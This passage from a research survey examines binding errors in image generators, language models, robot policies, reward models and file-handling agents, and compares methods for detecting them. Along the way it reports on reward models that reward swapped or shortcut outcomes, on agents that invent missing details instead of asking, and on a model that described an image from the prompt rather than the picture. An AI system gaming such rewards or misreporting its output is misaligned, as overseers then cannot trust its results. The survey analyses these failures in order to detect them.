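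Separate entries are not enough for every model. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the prompts described each person in a labelled block, much like a structured caption, but Qwen-Image-Edit still often gave people someone else's expression. The researchers did not try the same descriptions as ordinary prose, so it is unclear whether the blocks helped.

A user can draw labeled boxes on a canvas to specify where each object goes, which a caption leaves to the generator. For example, the user might draw one box for a dog and another for a cat. Software can then steer the attention for "brown dog" into the first box and the attention for "black cat" into the second. This addresses leakage between regions and works even for two objects of the same kind, such as a red dog and a blue dog.

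The measured benefits of layout information are smaller than this reasoning suggests. In Park and Han's experiment, a correct map of which phrase belongs where helped slightly, but the map was used during training, so the result is only a rough guide to what boxes would do for a user. Yamaki and colleagues came closer to the use of boxes by assigning objects to the left or right half of the picture while the generator was drawing it. This made little difference to Sana, which gained far more from the reworded prompt. Their test used ambiguous sentences, and halves are much coarser than boxes, so a test with crowded scenes could turn out differently.

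Boxes also cannot express every assignment. Boxes around a dog and a cat do not show which is chasing the other, and a box around a hat does not show who owns it.

A computer program is an even stricter format. It assigns each colour to a particular shape, so the colour cannot leak to another shape when the program runs. The language model can still misread the request while writing the program. In Hu and colleagues' tests, programs written by GPT-6 Astra met exact requirements on quantity far more often than image generators did, but the tests covered exact numbers more than binding.

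Reference pictures create another binding problem, because the generator must take the right element from each picture. OpenAI recommends numbering the references and stating what each one is for, such as subject, clothing or background. For example, an instruction to place the dog from the second image beside the woman from the first identifies the source of both the dog and the woman.

### Getting what one first wanted, or settling

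Rewording a prompt can bring users closer to what they wanted, or it can move their request towards what the model does easily. For example, a user who asks for a brown banana and a green bear, and gets the colours swapped six times, may eventually ask for an ordinary banana. The last prompt in the log then matches its picture, even though the user has given up on the original idea.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs of both in 107,051 sequences of Midjourney prompts from early 2023. Prompts grew longer over long sequences, which suggests that users were adding details they had left out. Later prompts also contained more repeated words and more stock phrases such as "highly detailed", which add little content but are believed by users to improve the picture. Don-Yehiya and colleagues interpret this second trend as a drift towards wording that works better with the model. Both trends come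 from the 645 sequences with at least ten prompts, and users this persistent may not be typical.

A change in style does not prove that the goal has changed, since someone who adds "highly detailed" may want the same scene as before. The replaced words in Zhu and colleagues' logs are stronger evidence of a changed goal, because they sometimes include the main subject. But a person may change the subject because they had a better idea or because they could not get the image they first wanted, and the logs do not show which.

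*Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhan, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic scores to compare pictures from the first and last prompts in about 30,000 Stable Diffusion sessions. It treats the first prompt as a record of what the user originally wanted. Most users' scores improved little. Zhan and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on how well someone writes prompts to begin with, and that seeing the pictures helps less than one might expect.

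We would also expect their result if many users changed their goals, since a picture of a new idea would fit the first prompt poorly. The first prompt also doesn't include everything a person wants. Someone who asks for "a dog" and later adds "brown" may have wanted a brown dog all along.

The copying experiment avoids this difficulty because the target stayed in view and could not change. Participants using DALL-E 3 adapted their prompts and got closer to the target, so adapting prompts can help people pursue a fixed goal. However, the researchers chose the target and paid a bonus for images that resembled it. People making pictures for themselves can lower their standards or stop at any time.

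Many users apparently stop rewording their prompts. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, users enlarged pictures from an average of 0.4 prompts per sequence, so at least 60% of sequences ended without an enlarged picture. Those sequences were not necessarily failures, because some users may have been content with the small version.

Users' expectations of a model may also shape a prompt before they type it. Lin argues that people left colour words out of prompts for Midjourney V3 because it interpreted them poorly, and used more of them once V4 could follow them. If so, some V3 users wanted particular colours but had learned not to ask for them. Those colours would not appear in a log of V3 prompts, so a picture in the wrong colours would not count as an error.

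In a better test, people would describe or sketch what they want before seeing any output, and researchers would later compare that record with the picture each person accepts. Without such a record, a developer cannot tell a satisfied user from one who has settled for less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn against using enlarged pictures and their prompts as training data for this reason. A model trained on them would learn to favour wording that suited the previous model, and each compromise would count as an example of what the user had wanted.

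## Instructions to language models, robots and reward models

Someone who asks for a picture can compare it with the prompt before using it, but a software agent may delete a file, or a robot move an object, before anyone can check how it interpreted the instruction. If a reward model misinterprets a goal, the system trained on its scores learns the wrong behaviour. Binding errors affect these systems unevenly. Language models handle binding well in short lists but make more errors as the lists grow. Many robots carry out a familiar task instead of the one in the instruction, and reward models can score the same behaviour differently when the wording of the goal changes.

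### Binding identifiers in language models

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name Bob's city. General knowledge provides the capitals, but only the text pairs Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models handle such pairs with binding identifiers, internal labels shared by both members of a pair. Alice and France have label 0, and Bob and Thailand have label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

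The labels are vectors that the model adds to its representation of each word. For a person e and a country a in pair k, the representations are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent the person or country, and the b terms represent the pair it belongs to. If this account is right, exchanging only the b terms of the two countries should make the model answer that Alice is in Bangkok and Bob is in Paris, even though the text is unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt made this exchange inside LLaMA 30B, an open model. The table shows how often the model's answer still matched the text.

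| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of labels makes them match again and restores the correct answers. When random vectors replaced the label differences, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. By deliberately producing a swap, the experiment shows that the model's answers depend on these labels. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

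### What happens with longer lists

Two pairs are easy to keep apart, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea". It found that models retrieve what Tim loves in three ways. The positional mechanism retrieves the food or drink in the fourth clause, the lexical mechanism retrieves the one in the same clause as "Tim", and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to "tea".

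To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers copied internal activity from one text into the model's processing of another, using texts for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the position that the mechanism indicated. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten groups, where the mechanism was reliable only for the first three and the last.

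The other two mechanisms often make up for the weak one, so the 20% is not a success rate. A formula that combined all three matched the model's distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Still, the result suggests that in a long list of people and their files, a model is more likely to confuse neighbours in the middle than the first person with the last.

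Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many word-task pairs a model can handle in a prompt. Each prompt listed the pairs, added distracting text and asked for the task paired with one of the words. Capacity was defined as the smallest number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between accuracy with one pair and chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could register. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones.

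Size alone did not explain the difference, since capacity in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 as models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. OLMo-2, a newer model, had a capacity of 16 both before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

By this definition, a model with a capacity of 16 gets about half of the questions wrong when given 16 pairs, so it cannot reliably handle that many. Even a model with high accuracy on single questions can make mistakes across a whole list. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), the largest of 16 models, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% of questions about eight pairs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight pairs right about 84% of the time.

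As with CLIP and BAGEL, some of the models' errors came from not using information that was in their internal state. Fourteen of the 16 models made enough errors to study. On those errors, a simple classifier that took the model's internal state as input found the correct task 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues then shifted the internal state of eight models towards the classifier's answer, which raised accuracy in all eight, by 16.8 percentage points on average.

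### Who did what to whom

Relations depend on word order and grammar, as they do in image prompts. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that has the same meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that has the same grammar but reverses the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models tested, the original sentence's representation was closer to that of the role-reversed version, whereas people rated the passive version as more similar to the original.

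In a second experiment with 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, Denning and colleagues found little information about roles in the models' hidden units, but some of BERT's attention heads captured the roles robustly. BERT was the only model whose heads they could test this way.

These results are weak evidence about current assistants. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters, and none had been trained on human feedback. The study also measured similarity between the models' representations and did not test their answers. A model's representation of a sentence could mostly reflect grammar and vocabulary, and the model could still answer correctly when asked who saved whom.

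*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested performance more directly, using an invented verb, "blorked". People did about equally well on active and passive test sentences, but the language models did reliably worse on passives. An invented verb has no typical agents or victims, so general knowledge helps less than it does with "saved" or "chased".

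### Instructions with several conditions

Practical instructions often combine many requirements. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 conditions at a time, all of which a program could check. The strongest model satisfied all the conditions at once less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three conditions or fewer.

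The study found only weak interaction between conditions, so multiplying their separate success rates gives a reasonable approximation of the overall rate. An overall success rate of 50% then implies about 91% for each condition when there are seven, and about 79% when there are three. As with long image prompts, a model can be moderately reliable on each condition and still often fail to meet all of them.

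Most of these failures are missed requirements, such as exceeding a word limit, rather than binding errors. *LIFT* (2026) comes closer to testing binding because its conditions apply to particular sections of a document. If the second section should contain a table and the third should not, a table in the third is leakage. When the number of conditions per section stayed the same, conditions elsewhere in the document only mildly affected frontier models such as GPT-5.5, while smaller models continued to get worse.

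According to *ComplexIF* (2026), published in November, frontier models score close to the maximum on older tests with a single request but do much worse when users impose several conditions over several turns of a conversation. The models also failed individual conditions, especially those about format, so combining conditions explains only part of the difficulty. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews earlier tests and notes that repeating the instruction at the end of a prompt often brings success back to 90–100%. In those cases the model could evidently follow the instruction but had given it too little weight.

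### Robots that follow the scene

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. A world-action model also learns to predict the next camera images. Researchers often test both kinds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are almost the same as its training tasks. A robot can therefore succeed by recognising the scene and repeating what it learned there, even if it ignores the instruction.

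Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same can show whether a robot is following the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in scenes that contained both. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

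Zhou and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", and it still picked up the salad dressing with nearly the same movement. In another demonstration, a robot could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) showed that robots do use language when the scene doesn't indicate the task. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of LIBERO's object tasks but only 10.0% of its goal tasks, which all take place in the same scene. On 50 new tasks that Fang and colleagues wrote for familiar scenes, the newer π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. When they removed the object that the training task involved, average success across three models on one group of new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had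 evidently been drawing the robots away from the correct one.

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, which may have been hard to grasp. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in simulation by requesting only objects the robots had learned to handle. It tested two vision-language-action models and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each robot completed the new request or the old task.

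| Setting and model | New request | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: π0.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation: GR00T N1.7 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation: FastWAM | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Simulation: LingBot-VA | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot: π0.5 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot: GR00T N1.7 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

Simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal representations with high accuracy, but the new instruction contributed little to the part of the model that generated movements. Jiang and colleagues also found that attention from the word for the new object could remain on the old object.

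These are errors of role, because the robot treats the wrong object as the one to pick up, but they don't show that robots confuse two things named in the same instruction. The cause seems closer to what makes an image generator put the astronaut on the horse. In many robot datasets, each scene appears with only one task, so the robot can learn which task to do from the scene without using the instruction.

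If habit is the cause, increasing the influence of language should help. Fang and colleagues calculated each movement twice, once with the instruction (a_l) and once without it (a₀), and then used

a = a₀ + ω(a_l − a₀).

Setting ω above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect, much as guidance does in image generators. Doing this with a separate model trained to act without language raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%, though most requests still failed.

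### The same goal in different words

The closest robot test of relational binding rewords the instruction but keeps the goal the same. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) asked three world-action models to move a mustard bottle so that "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" or, in another version, so that "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". Both sentences request the same movement, so the robot's behaviour should stay the same, unlike in a minimal pair, where it should change.

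Across 12 goals, robots reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often when the description began with the object to be moved (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). For the mustard bottle, they succeeded in 20 of 24 trials with that wording and 2 of 24 with the other. But the other wording worked better for placing a cube behind a bowl, so no single rule about wording suits every goal.

Some of the robot's failures may start in the language component. Abbas and colleagues tested the text encoder of one model, FLUX 3 Action, on ten of the goals without any images. It interpreted all ten correctly when the description began with the object to be moved, but only four when the description began with the other object. In all six errors, the encoder reversed the relation, for example by placing the mustard to the left of the box. The test isolates a binding error in a component the robot depends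 on, but it doesn't prove that these reversals caused the robot's failures.

The trials also exposed a weakness in scoring. In one, the robot was told to move the cube behind the bowl, but it got the cube there by moving the bowl. The trial counted as a success because the final arrangement matched the request. Any automatic score based only on final positions will count such trials as successes, and these scores can also be used as training signals.

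### Reward models and swapped outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A reward model calculates that reward, which saves people from programming it separately for every task. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP for this purpose. If t(l) is CLIP's vector for a goal l and i(s) its vector for a picture of the current state s, the reward is their cosine similarity:

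R(s, l) = t(l)·i(s) / (‖t(l)‖ ‖i(s)‖).

A simulated humanoid robot learned to kneel from the single description "a humanoid robot kneeling". Of the eight poses tested, it mastered five, put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues attributed the failures to known limits of vision-language models, such as weak spatial reasoning, and expected larger models to overcome most of them. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) likewise reported that larger models gave more accurate rewards. Each of the humanoid's goals involved only one figure, so they could not show whether the reward stays accurate when two objects are swapped.

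Suppose the text encoder ignored word order. Let l be "the red block is in the left bowl and the green block is in the right bowl", and let l′ be the same sentence with the colours exchanged. Then t(l) = t(l′), so under the formula a picture that perfectly matches l′ would earn the full reward for l, although both blocks are in the wrong bowls.

Such a scorer can favour the wrong result if that result is easier to achieve. Suppose each block starts closer to the wrong bowl, so a robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts to place the blocks correctly but in 80% of its attempts to place them the other way round. The correct arrangement earns 1, and a failed attempt earns 0.

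| Scorer | Reward for swapped arrangement | Average reward for trying the correct one | Average reward for trying the swapped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to binding | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Partly sensitive | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fully sensitive | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The partly sensitive scorer always gives the correct arrangement a higher score, yet the robot still gets more reward on average by attempting the swapped one. Attempting the correct arrangement yields a higher average reward only if the swapped arrangement scores below 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order, so the middle row is the more realistic case. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise as the robot learned the wrong task.

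Newer reward models are vision-language models that score a video of a robot from 1 to 5 against a written goal. They still make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave a 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and a 2 to a successful one. It also gave a 5 when the robot was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. These errors concern what happened, not which object the goal refers to.

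Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested how scores depend on wording. They collected 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals, about nine per video. Some paraphrases replaced words, some changed the sentence structure, and others described the desired result instead of the action, or the action instead of the result. The table gives the percentage of videos with at least one contradiction, meaning a score of 1 or 2 with one wording and 4 or 5 with another.

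| Reward model | Different words | Different structure | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1 | 32.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

RoboReward-8B, which was trained specifically to score robots, was more consistent than the much larger general models. However, the test may have favored some models. Its videos come from a collection by the team that developed RoboReward-8B. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also helped filter out paraphrases that changed the meaning, so the remaining paraphrases may suit those two models better than the others.

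When Jeung and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several videos, models with fewer of these contradictions chose better videos, even when their average errors were similar.

To show that a reward model binds correctly, an evaluation has to include both paraphrases, which should leave the score unchanged, and swapped assignments, which should lower it. A scorer that ignored word order would pass a test that only reordered the words of a sentence, but it would also give full reward when the assignments were swapped. The best evidence on swaps comes from the fashion test described earlier, where a score based on a vision-language model's answers was seldom higher for the wrong description, unlike CLIPScore. This suggests that newer scorers would reject most simple swaps, but robot videos are harder to interpret than pictures of outfits.

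### Anna's drafts and Ben's copies

Software agents that handle people's files have to interpret possessives correctly. The instruction "Move Anna's drafts to Ben's folder and delete Ben's old copies" contains three possessives. An agent could assign each one to either person, which gives 2³ = 8 possible assignments, only one of which is correct. The table assumes that each person's files start in that person's own folder.

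| Drafts moved | Destination | Old copies deleted | Visible sign of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Ben's folder | Ben's | None, because this is correct |
| Anna's | Ben's folder | Anna's | Ben's old copies remain and Anna's are gone |
| Anna's | Anna's folder | Ben's | Anna's drafts have not moved |
| Anna's | Anna's folder | Anna's | Anna's drafts have not moved, and her old copies are gone |
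| Ben's | Ben's folder | Ben's | No drafts have moved |
| Ben's | Ben's folder | Anna's | No drafts have moved, and Anna's old copies are gone |
| Ben's | Anna's folder | Ben's | Ben's drafts are in Anna's folder |
| Ben's | Anna's folder | Anna's | Ben's drafts are in Anna's folder, and her old copies are gone |

In six of the seven wrong outcomes, Anna's drafts are missing from Ben's folder, which anyone who opens it will notice. The exception is the second row, where the agent moves the right drafts but deletes Anna's old copies instead of Ben's. A user who finds Ben's old copies still in place may assume the agent forgot to delete them and delete them by hand. Ben's folder then looks as the user intended, and the only remaining sign of the error is that Anna's old copies are missing from her folder, which nobody has a particular reason to check.

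A visible error can also distract from a hidden one. In the last row, the user will notice that Ben's drafts are in the wrong folder and can move them back, but this doesn't restore Anna's old copies, and the user may never learn that they are gone. Which files get deleted is the hardest assignment to check, and it matters most because deletion may be permanent.

The order of the steps creates another risk. Suppose the agent decides who owns a file by which folder it is in. After the first step, Anna's drafts are in Ben's folder, so a search for Ben's old files may include some of hers. The agent bound every name correctly when it read the sentence, but moving Anna's drafts made it treat them as Ben's.

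The instruction also does not specify how old a copy has to be, or whether "old copies" means copies of Anna's drafts or of anything. If the agent chooses an interpretation the user did not intend, the cause is underspecification or ambiguity, and perfect binding would not have prevented the mistake.

### Do binding errors limit what people can specify?

When a person states a goal to an AI system in words, its meaning often depends on the structure of the sentence as well as the vocabulary. In the example, swapping Anna and Ben keeps the same words but describes an outcome the user does not want. A system may register all the words and still lose the structure or fail to act on it, so a correct sentence does not guarantee that the system will pursue the goal it expresses.

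Minimal pairs are enough to show that meaning depends on structure, but whether systems lose that structure has to be tested. The evidence that they do is strong for robots in familiar scenes and for language models given long lists. It is more indirect for reward models, where the tests mostly concern paraphrases. This evidence does not imply that words cannot express goals or that most instructions fail.

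People understand these sentences easily, so the fault lies with the models and not with language. English assigns the old copies to Ben, and a competent colleague would delete the right files. Jiang and colleagues' results support this too, because a robot that represents the new target but picks up the old one did not fail because the instruction was unclear. Since the limit doesn't belong to language itself, better systems could remove it. But someone who instructs a present-day system has to communicate with that system, so a clear sentence is necessary but may not be enough.

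Users can often fix a failed instruction by rephrasing it, and repeating an instruction can restore performance almost completely. But they have to notice the error first, and rephrasing an instruction after the agent has deleted Anna's files will not bring them back. Rephrasing can also make matters worse, since the wording that helped robots place the mustard bottle was less successful than the alternative for placing a cube behind a bowl. When a robot's movements depend mainly on the scene, new wording may have little effect.

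Rewording is particularly risky with reward models because it can change the score without changing the behaviour. A developer who tries several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest reward may have found the wording that most inflates the score. As with other models, rewording also takes time and may tempt the developer to settle for an easier goal.

The most serious objection is that newer models make fewer errors. Newer training methods were associated with a much higher binding capacity, and GPT-5.5 handled conditions that applied to separate sections well. The recall tests only included models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models. A current assistant may well interpret a short instruction with two people and three possessives correctly nearly every time.

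Even an agent that assigns each possessive correctly 99.9% of the time will get an owner wrong in about 3 in 1,000 instructions like the one about Anna and Ben, assuming its errors are independent. An organisation that gives its agents 10,000 such instructions a day would have about 30 errors daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents are allowed to delete, and on whether anyone checks results that are almost always right.

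Models can also improve on general benchmarks without improving at binding. LIBERO-Plus measures how well robots cope with changes in lighting, camera position, wording and other conditions. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scores 84.6% on it overall, and OpenVLA-OFT scores 71.4%. But when Jiang and colleagues asked the same kind of robot for a different object in a familiar scene, it completed the request in only 11.5% of simulated trials.

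## Finding a misreading that the system does not report

A user asks for "a red cup to the left of a blue bowl" and receives a blue cup to the left of a red bowl. The picture contains both objects and both colours, has the cup on the left, and looks as finished as a correct one would. A viewer may notice a missing bowl, but will notice swapped colours only if they remember which colour each object was supposed to be.

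A generator that has lost the link between "red" and "cup" may also have no doubt to report, because it no longer has two readings of the sentence to compare. Even models that can express doubt in words often don't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about pictures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. An AI judge produced these figures, and a second judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. Neither judge labelled the correct answers, so the models may hedge just as often when they are right.

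Repeating a request exposes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Kelly and colleagues also required models to answer four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Roughly half of the shortfall on this test came from versions that a model got wrong in all six of its recorded attempts. Comparing those six answers would often not have revealed the error.

### When a clarifying question helps

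A system can usefully ask a question when a sentence has two correct readings. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", only the user knows who has the telescope, and one short question settles it. The prompt about the cup and the bowl has one correct reading, so the user has nothing to clarify. A system that misread it would have no reason to ask unless it first detected that its reading might be wrong.

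Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that language models often commit to one interpretation of an underspecified query instead of asking for clarification, then give a confident wrong answer. When told to ask, the models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises similar results from earlier work. In one study, ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, especially as conversations went on. In another, agents that used software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs each task that calls for a question with a similar one in which the agent should go ahead, so an agent cannot score well by always asking.

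Li and colleagues train models to ask better questions by rewarding the information that a question brings in. The reward for a question is

log p(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it),

where a separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90%, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the question was too vague to help, the reward is zero. A second reward depends on whether the query carries the label "ambiguous" in the training data, which teaches the model when to ask. A clear sentence that the model has misread would not carry that label, so this training gives the model no reason to ask about it.

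Another possible trigger is a failed action. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a system in which a component questions the user after a call to a software tool fails because information is missing. The paper warns that acting too early on a vague instruction can cause irreversible mistakes. A binding error seldom triggers this safeguard, because a call that deletes the wrong person's file can still succeed.

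### Checking the cup and the bowl

Since the system will not report a swap, someone or something has to compare the output with the request. The simplest automatic method is VQAScore, which puts one yes-or-no question to a vision-language model M. Kamath and colleagues give it as

VQAScore = P_M("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No.").

The score is the probability that the judge model assigns to "Yes". It should be low for the swapped picture, but the judge makes the whole comparison in one step and may itself mix up the colours. The score also doesn't show what is wrong with the picture.

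TIFA splits the prompt into atoms and asks a question about each. How much this helps depends on the wording of the questions. The table shows the correct answers for the swapped picture.

| Atom | Loose question | Answer | Question that names the object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Is there a cup? | Yes | Is there a cup? | Yes |
| Red | Is anything red? | Yes | Is the cup red? | No |
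| Bowl | Is there a bowl? | Yes | Is there a bowl? | Yes |
| Blue | Is anything blue? | Yes | Is the bowl blue? | No |
| Left of | Is one thing to the left of another? | Yes | Is the cup to the left of the bowl? | Yes |

The loose questions check only whether each word in the prompt matches something in the image, so a judge that answered every question correctly would still approve the swap. With other kinds of binding, "Is there a chase?" cannot detect reversed roles, and "Is there a hat?" cannot detect a hat on the wrong person. Naming the object is not always enough. If the prompt asks for a red cup and a blue cup, "Is the cup red?" has no clear answer, so the question has to be "How many cups are red?" or refer to each cup by its position.

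If aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, âᵢ the judge's answer and N the number of questions, TIFA's score is the share of answers that match:

TIFA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ].

With accurate answers, the swapped picture scores 5/5 on the loose questions and 3/5 on the others. Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced, replaces each match with the probability that the judge assigns to the expected answer. It then takes an arithmetic or a geometric mean:

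AM = (1/N) Σᵢ P_M(aᵢ) and GM = (Πᵢ P_M(aᵢ))^(1/N).

Suppose the judge assigns 0.95 to the expected answer when the picture is right and 0.10 when it is wrong. The arithmetic mean for the swapped picture is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10)/5 = 0.61, and the geometric mean is (0.95³ × 0.10²)^(1/5) ≈ 0.39. With the loose questions, both means would be 0.95.

TIFA uses a language model to write its questions, and the model may leave out parts of a long prompt. Soft-TIFA fills in templates instead, so every atom gets a question, but this works only for prompts that follow the same templates. Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the same vision-language model as judge, TIFA reached 0.916, VQAScore 0.924 and the geometric version of Soft-TIFA 0.945.

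LogicVal's checker, by Abraham and colleagues, uses a vision system only to list what is in the picture and leaves the verdict to a logic program. For the cup and the bowl, it would work like this:

1. An object detector finds the two objects, and CLIP classifies their attributes.
2. Software writes the result as facts: object 1 is a blue cup, object 2 is a red bowl, and object 1 is to the left of object 2.
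3. A logic solver looks for objects x and y that satisfy cup(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ bowl(y) ∧ blue(y) ∧ left(x, y).
4. It finds none, so the picture fails.

The solver cannot match a colour to the wrong object, because each colour is attached to a numbered object. If the detector lists the objects correctly, the verdict will be right. The published version handles only cubes, spheres and cylinders. On scenes of these shapes, it reached an ROC-AUC of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the generator.

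That result measures the checker's vision more than its logic. The same solver produced the reference verdicts from the researchers' own records of each picture, so the comparison could not reveal errors in the logic. The test also avoids the difficult step of translating English into logic. Abraham and colleagues wrote each requirement in logic first and derived the English prompt from it, whereas a user starts with an English sentence. Software that translated that sentence could attach "red" to the bowl, and the solver would then approve the wrong picture.

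Another method is to describe the output so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A description such as "A blue cup stands to the left of a red bowl" makes the swap easy to notice. The description has to be based on the picture alone. In Davis's 2024 tests, ChatGPT described a rabbit with four ears when its picture showed two, as one would expect if the description were based on the request.

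*FineGRAIN* automates a similar comparison. A language model reads the prompt and writes a neutral question, such as "How many dogs are in this image?" A vision-language model answers it without seeing the prompt, and the language model compares the answer with the request. The researchers hid the prompt because, for some kinds of failure, the vision-language model was more likely to confirm that the image matched the prompt when it could see the prompt. "What colour is the cup?" is therefore a safer question than "Is the cup red?", although it still names the object.

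A minimal pair gives a further check. A judge can score the same picture against the user's prompt and against its swapped version, "a blue cup to the left of a red bowl". Suppose the picture shows the swapped version, and a lenient judge scores it 0.85 against the user's prompt and 0.93 against the swapped one. The picture would pass a threshold of 0.8, but comparing the scores shows that it fits the wrong prompt better.

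Alternatively, the generator can draw both prompts. If the cup is blue in both pictures, at least one of them is wrong. How well this works depends on why the generator errs. If it always draws the more familiar combination, the two pictures will always match, which reveals the fault every time. If it swaps the colours at random in 10% of pictures, comparing the two catches 90% of the swaps in the first picture but also wrongly flags 10% of the correct first pictures. The remaining swaps are missed because both pictures are wrong and therefore differ as expected.

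### How checkers fail

A checker that was accurate when its developers tested it can become inaccurate as generators change. GenEval uses an object detector to find objects and CLIP to name their colours. When it was released in 2023, its results matched human judgments on 83% of pictures. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 new human judgments and found that the automatic scores had fallen further and further below the human ones.

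| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| SD3.5-large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

They call this benchmark drift. For the last model in the table, the difference is 17.7 points. Developers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, so an error of this size can hide real progress. The error also changes the ranking. People ranked Gemini first of these six models, while GenEval ranked it third. Part of the problem is that GenEval's fixed rules don't suit some correct pictures. For example, it may reject a picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap.

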